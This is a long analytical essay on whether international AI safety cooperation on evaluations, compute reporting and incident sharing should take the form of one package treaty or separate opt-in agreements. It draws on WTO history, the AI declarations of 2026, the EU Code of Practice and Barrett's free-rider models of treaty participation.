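# Separate opt-in agreements or one package deal: how to structure international cooperation on AI safety

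## The choice between one package and several agreements

An international agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) can be a single treaty on several subjects, which each government accepts or refuses as a whole, or a set of treaties that governments can join separately. Trade negotiators have argued over the same choice since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

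Suppose a government is considering three draft texts. The first covers evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. The second covers compute reporting, in which developers and data-centre owners tell a public authority how much computing power they hold or have used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), chips or megawatts. The third covers incident sharing, in which governments tell one another when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it, in enough detail for others to guard against the same failure. All three are aimed mainly at frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

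The sponsors can offer these three texts separately or as a package that states must sign in full. Suppose the government likes the incident text, can accept evaluations, and regards the size of its data centres as a military secret. If the texts are separate, it joins the first two. If they come as a package, it must either accept compute reporting or stay out of all three, in which case the other states also lose its incident reports. A package may suit a second government better, though. That government may care only about its rival's compute, and may be willing to open its own models to foreign testers only in exchange for those figures. If the texts are separate, it has no assurance of getting them.

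### What a state does when it joins

Under most treaties with many parties, a state takes on no positive duties under the text by signing, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). Signing signals that the state intends to take further steps toward joining, and until it does, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The usual next step is ratification, in which the state consents to the obligations by depositing a formal document with the depositary, the office or government that keeps the treaty and the list of its parties. The time between signing and ratifying lets a parliament approve the treaty and pass the laws it requires. Even after parliament approves, the state's consent counts internationally only when the document reaches the depositary.

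A state that did not sign a treaty can often join by accession, which takes one step and has the same legal effect as ratification. If accession is open, any state willing to accept the obligations may join later without negotiating its entry.

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a reservation must not contradict the treaty's object and purpose, and negotiators may forbid reservations altogether. A package deal that allows generous reservations works in practice like a set of opt-in agreements, because states can join without accepting every provision.

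An agreement's obligations become binding when it enters into force, which can be long after a particular state has ratified it. Negotiators commonly require a minimum number of ratifications first. They can also require that certain kinds of states be among those ratifying. For the compute text, these might be the states that host most of the world's AI chips. A requirement that participants cover a given share of the relevant activity before an agreement takes effect is called critical mass.

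Consensus is a rule for adopting a text. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), which negotiates in long rounds covering many subjects, it requires only that no member present objects, so a single objection blocks the text (Wolfe 2008, *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*).

Finally, a commitment may be legally binding or only political, and its title does not settle which. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Yet the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong of 1984 is a treaty, and the United Nations advises looking at what the parties intended in each case. A political commitment needs no ratification and can start on the day leaders announce it, but a government that later ignores it breaks no treaty. Legal force is a separate question from structure, since leaders could announce a political package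 or ratify three binding treaties one by one.

### Three structures, four dimensions

In a package deal, governments negotiate several issues together, and each state must accept all of the results or none. A plurilateral agreement covers one subject and is made among some members of a larger body, who may keep the benefits to themselves or extend them to all members. A modular agreement is a set of separate instruments, or modules, usually under a common framework. States may join each module separately. Environmental negotiators have a standard version of this form, called the framework convention and protocol. It starts with a general treaty that imposes few duties, followed by specific treaties that its parties may join separately. The United Nations gives the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol as an example.

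These names cover four choices that negotiators can make independently: how many issues a state must accept together, who may negotiate, who may join later, and whether outsiders receive the benefits.

| What varies | A treaty at one end | A treaty at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a state must accept together | WTO Agreement (1994): 17 trade agreements at once | Tokyo Round customs valuation code (1979): one subject alone |
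| Who may negotiate | Trade Facilitation Agreement (2013): every WTO member | Information Technology Agreement (1996): a group of 29 |
| Who may join later | Anti-personnel mine convention (1997): any state | Agreement on technical rules for wheeled vehicles (1998): only countries with a set link to one UN regional commission, and certain regional organisations |
| Who receives the benefits | Information Technology Agreement: every WTO member | Government Procurement Agreement: its parties only |

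A small group of World Trade Organization members launched the Information Technology Agreement, which abolished tariffs on computers and similar goods, and the whole membership gained from it. *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2017) calls this type of agreement open. Its example of the exclusive type is the Government Procurement Agreement, under which countries let one another's firms compete for public contracts. Both agreements are plurilateral, so a negotiator can learn little from that word alone about whether outsiders will free-ride, that is, benefit from others' cooperation without taking on its obligations.

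Some structures between a single package and fully separate agreements look useful for AI. A state that joins the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must accept at least two of its protocols, according to the United Nations handbook. An AI framework could similarly require each state to accept any two of the three texts.

A critical-mass agreement can be negotiated by very few governments. Jones (2014), in *Which Way Forward for the WTO*, used export statistics to estimate roughly how many countries would be needed to cover 90% of world exports in a sector. Eight would be enough for automotive products, seven for pharmaceuticals and sixteen for textiles. Frontier AI is probably at least as concentrated as pharmaceuticals, so a handful of governments could write an agreement that covers nearly all of it, while everyone else has no say in what counts as an incident or a dangerous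 capability.

Letting others join later solves only part of this problem. Jones points out that a founding group tends to write its own current practices into the text, and that founders may demand more of newcomers than they accepted themselves. Open accession removes those extra demands, but the text stays as the founders wrote it unless they agree to reopen it.

A single agreement can also provide some benefits to everyone and reserve others for its participants. Adlung and Mamdouh report that the signatories of the Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft dropped their duties on aircraft from every WTO member but kept the seats on the supervising committee for themselves. Participants in an AI agreement might warn every government of a dangerous flaw but share detailed test methods only with each other. Economists call a benefit that participants can withhold from outsiders a club good. Club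 goods give outsiders a reason to join, unlike warnings they would receive anyway.

### The two meanings of "single undertaking"

Trade lawyers call a package deal a "single undertaking," a term that has caused much confusion because it refers to two different rules.

A package deal can combine two rules. The first applies during negotiations, when any chapter that negotiators have finished stays provisional until they finish the last one. The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* states this rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." The second applies to the result, which every member must accept in full. The WTO's *Doha Round Texts and related documents* (2009) describes the Doha Round, which began in 2001, as a package of about 20 subjects that each country would sign with one signature and no picking and choosing. Doha was meant to follow both rules, but a concept note quoted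 by the Third World Network, an advocacy group, dates the "jettisoning" of the approach to 2011.

Governments can negotiate several agreements as a package and still accept them separately, as they did in the Tokyo Round of trade talks (1973–79). Wolfe notes that ministers launched the round as "one undertaking" whose elements would move forward together. It ended in nine separate agreements, most of them known as codes, and each government chose which to join. Some countries, mainly developed ones, joined all the codes, and many others joined none, according to *Single Undertaking* (Patel 2003), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

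In the Uruguay Round (1986–94), the acceptance rule ended up covering more than the negotiating rule. The declaration that launched the round put the single-undertaking clause in its part on goods. Services had a separate mandate and negotiating group, which Patel says developing countries had wanted. By the end, the clause had come to mean that every member must accept all the results, including those on services. Patel regards this as an imposition on developing countries. Wolfe stresses that they took on rules about investment and intellectual property in exchange for industrial countries accepting new rules on textiles and tropical products. The two readings are compatible, since developing countries could have received something in return and still had little choice about accepting.

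Negotiating the three AI texts together lets a government give ground in one draft for a gain in another, and requiring states to accept all three protects that gain. If states negotiate the drafts together but may then choose which to join, a government that softened its demands on compute to get tougher evaluations may find that its counterpart joins only the compute text. If three expert groups work separately and a closing document then requires states to accept all three results, every state has the same duties, but the negotiators have had much less opportunity to trade concessions across subjects.

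Jones distinguishes a single undertaking, in which no issue is settled until all of them are, from consensus, which requires every party to agree. Splitting a package into three texts therefore removes only some of the power to block. If every government keeps a veto over each text, one of them can still hold up the text on evaluations because it wants something on compute. Jones also sees some benefit in consensus. She argues that four West African cotton producers would hardly have got rich countries' cotton subsidies onto the WTO's agenda without the leverage it gave them.

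Packages also tend to be less strict than their slogans suggest. The declarations that opened the Uruguay and Doha rounds both allowed members to put early agreements into effect before the rest was ready. Adlung and Mamdouh count few uses of that clause in the Doha Round, the best known being the Trade Facilitation Agreement. Wolfe finds that exemptions and special treatment in the finished Uruguay package left members with considerably different obligations. Patel concludes that the single undertaking is not a binding norm, while Wolfe thinks the WTO cannot succeed without it as long as members trade concessions across the whole field and expect them to balance out only over time. Sponsors of an AI package would face the same tension. They could let incident sharing start early, or give some states longer to begin reporting compute, but each exception would reduce the leverage they wanted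 from a package even as it made the package easier to accept.

### The order of the decisions

A government choosing among these structures should first ask, for each agreement, who would gain by staying out. An incident-sharing agreement can attract members on its own if states outside it would miss warnings they need. But if participants in a compute-reporting agreement publish their figures, a state could stay out, keep its own figures secret, and still read everyone else's.

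Whether to link agreements depends on states' incentives to join them. An agreement that states want to join for its own sake doesn't need to be linked to another, and linking it would expose it to disputes over unrelated subjects. Where states gain by staying out, the sponsors need to offset that advantage. They can include a benefit in the agreement that only participants receive, or they can use issue linkage, which makes agreement or compliance on one issue depend on another.

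Agreements also differ in who must join before they are worth having. Incident sharing may help as soon as two governments start. Limits that depend on knowing where the world's computing power is will not work if a large holder is missing, so an agreement on such limits may need a critical-mass clause. That clause would give bargaining power to any holder whose absence would block the agreement.

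If the earlier decisions lead to more than one agreement, the last decision is how to keep them consistent. Trade negotiators adopted the Uruguay Round's single undertaking partly because they thought the Tokyo Round codes had fragmented the system, with different countries under different rules on related subjects. Three AI agreements with three memberships could create the same problem. If the compute agreement defines a frontier model by the operations used in training and the evaluations agreement defines it by test scores, a developer may have to report a model that nobody is obliged to test.

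## What governments have agreed on AI by December 2026

Most of the international texts a negotiator could build on date from the second half of 2026, and most are political statements. Two are treaties. One comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, and the other founds a new organisation in Shanghai. The table also includes a British proposal that nobody has yet negotiated and a European Union (EU) code that companies can sign chapter by chapter.

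| Instrument | Issues accepted together | Who negotiates | Who may join later | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026), a statement | Three requests | A group of national leaders | Leaders of any country | Everyone |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026), a statement | Three commitments | Governments and AI companies | New endorsers | Everyone, from published test results; perhaps only participants, from alerts |
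| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026), a statement | Protection of AI technology and its supply chains | The US and partners in its Pax Silica group | More partners expected | Mainly signatories |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026), a treaty | Membership of one body | 29 founding states | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024), a treaty | The whole text, with a choice about private companies | Council members, the EU and 11 other states | Other states, by invitation | Mainly people in the member states |
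| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | No duties | All UN members | No joining needed | Everyone |
| EU Code of Practice (2025), for companies | Each of three chapters alone | Independent experts, with companies and others consulted | Any provider of general-purpose models | Signatories, who get a simpler way to show they obey EU law |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | Four guardrails | G20 members | Undecided | Undecided |

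### From the Call to the Paris Declaration

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries as of 21 September, plus the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Call remains open to others.

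Its endorsers want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Endorsing these requests does not require a leader to take any specific immediate action.

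Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call. This time AI companies signed alongside governments. The version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories and contains three commitments.

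The first is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, drawing partly on the existing network of national AI institutes. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The second concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to provide mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments only recognise that the law should establish who is responsible for large-scale damage.

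The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning, and its wording is the most tentative. Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and exchanging timely information about serious ones. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise here is that governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

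Paris falls short of what the Call's endorsers wanted. They had asked for mandatory testing and an international institution. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, and the institution was left out. The companies' presence is a likely reason, since promising to undergo tests is harder than demanding them of others. But the governments were also a different group and may have wanted different things. Paris also adds the shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels to what the Call covered.

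The Paris Declaration is formally a package, since a government cannot sign only the part on incidents. In practice, a signatory that dislikes one commitment can usually rely on a qualification such as "as appropriate" to do very little about it, much as a state can use broad reservations to limit its obligations under a treaty.

Neither of the texts that leaders signed in September and November covers compute reporting, so a government that wanted to sponsor an agreement on it would have to start from treaty drafts by researchers.

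Published copies of the Paris declaration differ on who signed it and what it says. It has no depositary of the kind a treaty would have, and several governments posted their own copies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy does not. The difference matters little in a statement of this kind, but in a binding agreement on compute, including or omitting the word could determine whether inspectors may enter a data centre.

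### Whether the Paris text has teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also notes that it sets no shared risk limits, so the signatories have not agreed on any level of danger at which a developer must stop. The wording supports these criticisms, since it sets no deadline for most of the work and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The strongest phrase, "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", refers to standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so it is about as strict as each country's own rules.

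Macron defended the result in a post on the day of the meeting. He argued that countries and companies have to act together because AI is advancing fast and brings real risks to collective security, and he said the meeting had won commitments on the three most pressing subjects. The signatories stress the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" and the need to build on existing frameworks. This is a reasonable case for starting with a political text, which also allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to make commitments even though their own government did not.

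The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Negotiators often accept weak terms to attract more members. In Paris the terms were weak and the two most important governments still didn't join, so CeSIA's complaint is stronger than it would be if nearly everyone had signed. The soft wording may, however, have been necessary to get any companies to sign.

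### The American group and the Chinese organisation

A few days later, the United States signed a different text, the San Francisco Declaration. It aims to keep AI technology and its supply chains out of a rival's reach, and contains little about whether the models are safe. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also counts ten. Other reports count nine, including InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times and leaves out Singapore.

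InternetUA reports that the signatories will identify critical infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection. They also promise to tighten control over AI technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage if transferred illicitly. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

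The declaration is useful to designers of safety agreements mainly for its structure. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies needed for AI, from minerals to chips. The group has 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Governments sign each of its declarations separately. In June 2026, 35 countries, more than the group has members, signed one on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Only ten signed the security text in November. So Pax Silica is already modular, though its modules aren't binding, and its members have been readier to sign up to opportunity than to measures aimed at China. The gap may narrow, since Jacob Helberg, an American official, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign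 the following week.

Bean defends Pax Silica but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it excludes Canada and Mexico. The Chinese objection is harsher. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the signatories as "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. Outsiders see a club good this way when they have no prospect of joining. If the same group also hosted a safety agreement, China would find it hard to join that agreement later, however open its accession clause.

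China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). China's foreign minister signed for Beijing, and the UN secretary-general attended. The declared purpose, to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, is broad enough to cover almost any AI issue. Members will have to decide later whether any safety rules they write should bind all of them or only those that opt in.

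### Who is in what

The next table uses the 21 September list for the Call and the Dutch list for Paris. It leaves out the European Commission's president, who endorsed the Call.

| Texts signed or endorsed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Call and Paris | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call and San Francisco | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris and San Francisco | Japan, United Kingdom |
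| Call, but neither declaration | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye |
| Paris, but neither of the others | France, Sierra Leone |
| San Francisco, but neither of the others | India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea, United States |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, among 29 founders |

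Five of the nine Paris governments had endorsed the Call, or six if the country that joined it the following day was one of the other four. France, which hosted the Paris meeting, is not on the September list. The Paris signatories nevertheless cite the Call as part of the groundwork for their text.

Twenty-nine governments have backed the Call or at least one of the two declarations. Ten have backed two of the three texts, but none has backed all three. The Netherlands would be the first if it signed the San Francisco text, as Helberg expected it to. The Shanghai organisation's membership may also overlap with the Call's, since most of its founders are African and Asian countries and the Call's endorsers include Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

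Low overlap between the lists does not prove that governments disagree, because leaders' statements like these are sometimes put together in days and a name may be missing only because an office did not reply in time. But a sponsor cannot treat any one list as the natural membership of a future agreement. The five governments in both the Call and Paris would be a plausible core for an agreement on evaluations or incidents, but almost no use for one on compute, because the United States and China are not among them.

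Among the agreements in the table, the United States has joined the San Francisco text and China has joined the Shanghai organisation. Neither has joined the Call or the Paris text. The two countries have accepted common language before, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI, at the first AI safety summit in November 2023.

### The Council of Europe convention and the UN bodies

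The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is legally binding on states that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

The negotiators wrote the treaty as a package but left parties a choice on the hardest question, whether it should bind private companies. Each party must address the risks from companies, but it may either apply the treaty's own obligations to them or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which. To reach agreement, the negotiators accepted that two parties can have quite different duties regarding the companies that build frontier models. Parties also need not apply the convention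 to activities that protect their national security. Joining late is harder than in the Call or Paris, because a non-European state that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation, and every existing party must consent to it.

The United Nations has the widest membership and requires the least of its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a regular forum for governments and others. No state has to sign anything, and free-riding is hardly a problem when the product is a public report. Separate agreements could all take their definitions from the panel, though the Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military uses of AI.

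### Signing by chapter: the EU Code of Practice

Companies, but not states, have signed an agreement on frontier AI chapter by chapter. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the EU considers to pose a systemic risk.

Most companies that signed the Code signed all of it. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, saying that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability. The European Commission's August 2025 list of full signatories also included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta did not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond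 the law.

Offering the chapters separately therefore got the Commission one important signature on safety, from a company that would probably have refused the whole Code over copyright. Separating them seems to have done little harm, since the other large developers did not use the option to drop chapters they disliked.

Governments should be careful in copying this. The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which it supports, is law. A company that skips a chapter must still meet the corresponding legal duties and show in some other way that it does so. xAI, for example, did not sign the copyright chapter but still has copyright obligations. A state that skips a module of an international agreement normally avoids the obligation altogether, so it has a much stronger incentive to pick and choose. The comparison suggests a design in which every member accepts a short list of duties, and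 separate modules spell out how to fulfil them.

A company can also treat a law-backed code and a political text quite differently. Google signed the whole Code, including its detailed measures, but did not join the much vaguer Paris Declaration.

### Two proposals still without a text

On 1 December 2026 EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, a summary of a Politico report. France's minister said that Europe had a strong role to play in shaping worldwide rules. The ministers were responding to warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged slower development of frontier models and proposed new laws, according to Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026). A week earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) had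 reported that Brussels was eyeing a global deal after the American midterm elections. The word "pact" suggests a single text but does not commit anyone to that structure.

The British plan is further along. The day before the ministers' call, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

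1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, and governments and the public are told.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third overlap heavily with the Paris commitments on incidents and evaluation. Compute is again absent. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If that help comes with no conditions, it won't give any government a reason to join the compact.

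The G20 has a clear advantage over Paris because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so if Britain presents the four guardrails as one compact, a government that rejects independent checks on its developers could also block incident reporting.

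## Finding out who gains by staying out

The statements that leaders signed in 2026 required little of their signatories, so they are poor evidence of how governments would respond to a more demanding agreement. A binding duty to test models or report compute would take staff, delay domestic companies' products and expose some secrets, while governments that stayed out would still get part of the benefit. Whether enough states would join anyway depends on what a state would get inside the agreement compared with outside it. Economists who study environmental treaties have a simple model of that comparison.

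### The free-rider model

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and a member can usually withdraw. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore examines what treaties can achieve without an outside enforcer. Economists call a treaty stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

In the simplest version of the model, N identical states face a shared problem. Joining the treaty means taking an action that costs c and gives a benefit of b to every state, including outsiders. The cost is larger than b, so no state would act alone, but smaller than Nb, so every state does better if all act than if none does. When k states have joined, each member gets kb − c and each outsider gets kb.

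Members will keep acting only while the treaty leaves them no worse off than they would be if they dropped it, so kb must be at least c. The stable group is the smallest one that meets this condition. If a member leaves a group of that size, the others would lose by carrying on, so they stop, and the state that left loses the benefit too. In a larger group, a member can leave, save c and still benefit from what the others do, because they still have reason to continue.

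Suppose there are 20 states, b is 1 and c is 3.5. Four states join, and each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The sixteen outsiders get 4 each. An outsider that became the fifth member would get only 1.5, so it stays out. If one of the four left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 if they kept cooperating, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. Universal cooperation would give every state 16.5, but it would not last, since any state could leave and get 19. Barrett notes that states gain most from free-riding when the others are cooperating.

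Together, the twenty states get 66 out of a possible 330. Making the action less burdensome lowers their total. If c falls to 1.5, two states are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, so only two join. The total then drops to 37, while the possible total rises to 370. Barrett reached a similar result with richer models, in which self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

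The result is much better when few countries matter. With five states instead of twenty, four would still join, and the five together would get 6 out of a possible 7.5. An agreement on frontier models may be closer to this case, because a handful of governments host nearly all the leading developers. An agreement that needs effort from every country whose hospitals and banks use AI is closer to the twenty-state case.

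Real states also differ, and a state that gains more than c from its own action will act whether or not others join it. The model also leaves out fairness and anger. In *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, van Aaken reports that people will accept a loss to punish free-riders, and suggests that altruism might explain some international cooperation that the standard model would not predict. But states cannot be studied in a laboratory, as van Aaken concedes, and findings about individuals may not apply to governments.

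Barrett (1999) names tuna fishing, pollution of the Black Sea, the ozone layer, biodiversity and climate change as problems that resemble this trap "in their primitive forms". The qualification matters because negotiators can change what a state gets by joining a treaty or staying out.

### When members can keep the benefit to themselves

The most direct change is to stop outsiders from receiving the benefit, which makes it a club good. The next table uses the same numbers (20 states, b = 1, c = 3.5) and varies how much of the benefit members withhold from outsiders.

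| States that have joined | Each member gets | Each outsider gets if nothing is withheld | Each outsider gets if half is withheld | Each outsider gets if everything is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 19 | 15.5 | 19 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 16.5 | no outsiders | no outsiders | no outsiders |

If members withhold everything from outsiders, a state outside a group of four gets 0 but would get 1.5 as the fifth member, so it joins. Every state after it joins for the same reason. Once all twenty are in, a state that left would fall from 16.5 to 0, so full membership is stable.

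An agreement with no members is also stable, because a state that started alone would lose 2.5, and three founders would still lose 0.5 each. Sponsors of a club therefore have to get four states to start together, after which the agreement grows without further help.

Partial withholding can also keep every state in, but the sponsors must recruit more states themselves before the rest gain by joining. If members withhold half of the benefit, no state would leave a full agreement, because its payoff would fall from 16.5 to 9.5. But an outsider facing a group of four gets 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. Every newcomer gains only once six states are in. If members withhold just a seventh, all twenty members would still stay, but eighteen would have to join before the nineteenth gained by joining.

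States can withhold a benefit from outsiders only if they can treat other states differently from one another. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives tariffs, visas and extradition as policies that a state can set separately for each partner. But a country cannot emit one amount of a polluting gas toward its friends and another toward everyone else. In AI, governments can reserve test methods, expert help and access to a testing institute for members. If a member stops its companies from releasing a dangerous model, however, every country is safer, including those that did nothing.

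Members must also be willing to carry out the exclusion. Withholding a warning about a flaw in a widely used AI system could hurt members too, since attackers might take over an outsider's computers and use them against everyone. Outsiders would know this and expect to get the warning anyway. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) raises a similar doubt about using trade restrictions to make countries join a climate treaty, because restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate. Barrett instead proposed breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. The free-rider model is therefore not an argument for a single package, even for Barrett, the economist most closely associated with it.

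### Which kind of benefit a duty produces

In the model, every additional member adds the same amount to the benefit, which is true of only some international problems. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts international problems by how the result depends on each country's actions. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because one country where the disease survives can reinfect the rest. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, so one capable country could do it for everybody. Other problems require only common standards, and each country gains by using the same units or formats as its partners.

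A government can find out which kind a proposed duty is by imagining two cases. In the first, every state complies except one ordinary state. In the second, one capable state complies and no others do.

| What the benefit depends on | One state stays out | One capable state acts alone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Benefit shrinks slightly | Small benefit | Free-riding |
| Weakest participant | Most of the benefit disappears | Almost no benefit | Doubt that everyone else will comply, or a state that is unable to |
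| Single best effort | No change, unless that state was the best placed | Nearly the whole benefit | Deciding who pays |
| Common standards | The outsider itself loses most | No benefit | Deciding whose standard to use |

Free-riding is the main obstacle only for duties whose benefits depend on total effort. If a benefit of 20 per state appears only when all twenty states act, a state that expects the others to act gains a net 16.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins. It needs reassurance that the others will act, which inspections or regular reports may provide. If a state is willing to comply but too poor, the others can pay for its compliance.

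A government should also check what a state gains by staying out, besides avoiding the burden of complying, because a duty can look like a weakest-participant case but give states different incentives. A country gains nothing from keeping smallpox. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, one unregulated developer might endanger everyone, just as one reservoir of smallpox would. But a state that stayed out could also gain a commercial or military lead, which would be larger the more faithfully the others complied, so assurance that the others will comply would make staying out more attractive.

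The test is best applied to each duty separately, because an agreement on one subject, such as evaluations, can contain several kinds. Devising an evaluation for hacking skills depends on the single best effort, since one good institute can do it and give the result to the world. The format for publishing results is a common standard. Testing every frontier model before release depends on the weakest participant if one untested model is enough to cause the harm, and a government may be tempted to spare its own companies the delay. Sponsors could leave the first duty to a willing institute, let experts settle the format, and use whatever incentives they have to get models tested.

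### Minimum participation and hold-up

Where free-riding is a real danger and members cannot withhold the benefit from outsiders, negotiators can add a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. If the treaty among the twenty states starts only after all of them ratify, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of 19, because the treaty never begins. It does better to ratify and get 16.5.

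Gilligan builds this condition into a model of treaty bargaining. If any invited state rejects a proposal, no state has to do anything and talks continue, so holding out only prolongs the negotiation. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties do not require every relevant state to ratify.

One reason is that the threat is hard to believe. Suppose nineteen states have ratified and the twentieth refuses. The nineteen could abandon the treaty and get nothing, or write a new one without the twentieth and get 15.5 each. They would probably write a new one, and the twentieth state knows it. The clause also loses its force once the treaty takes effect, unless the treaty lapses when membership falls below the minimum.

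A lower threshold is easier to reach but brings back some of the free-riding. If twelve ratifications are enough, each of the twelve members gets 8.5 and each of the eight outsiders gets 12. Every state would prefer to be among the eight, so each has a reason to wait. Gilligan compares this to the puzzle about voting, in which people stay at home because they expect others to turn out. If too many states wait, the treaty fails, and they regret not having ratified.

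Clauses of this kind also invite hold-up, in which a state whose consent is required demands special terms for giving it. In the example, the last of the twenty states to ratify can block a treaty worth 16.5 to each of the other nineteen, or 313.5 in all, so it can ask for money, exemptions or a concession on another issue. It may also decline to ratify, as several states have done with the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it.

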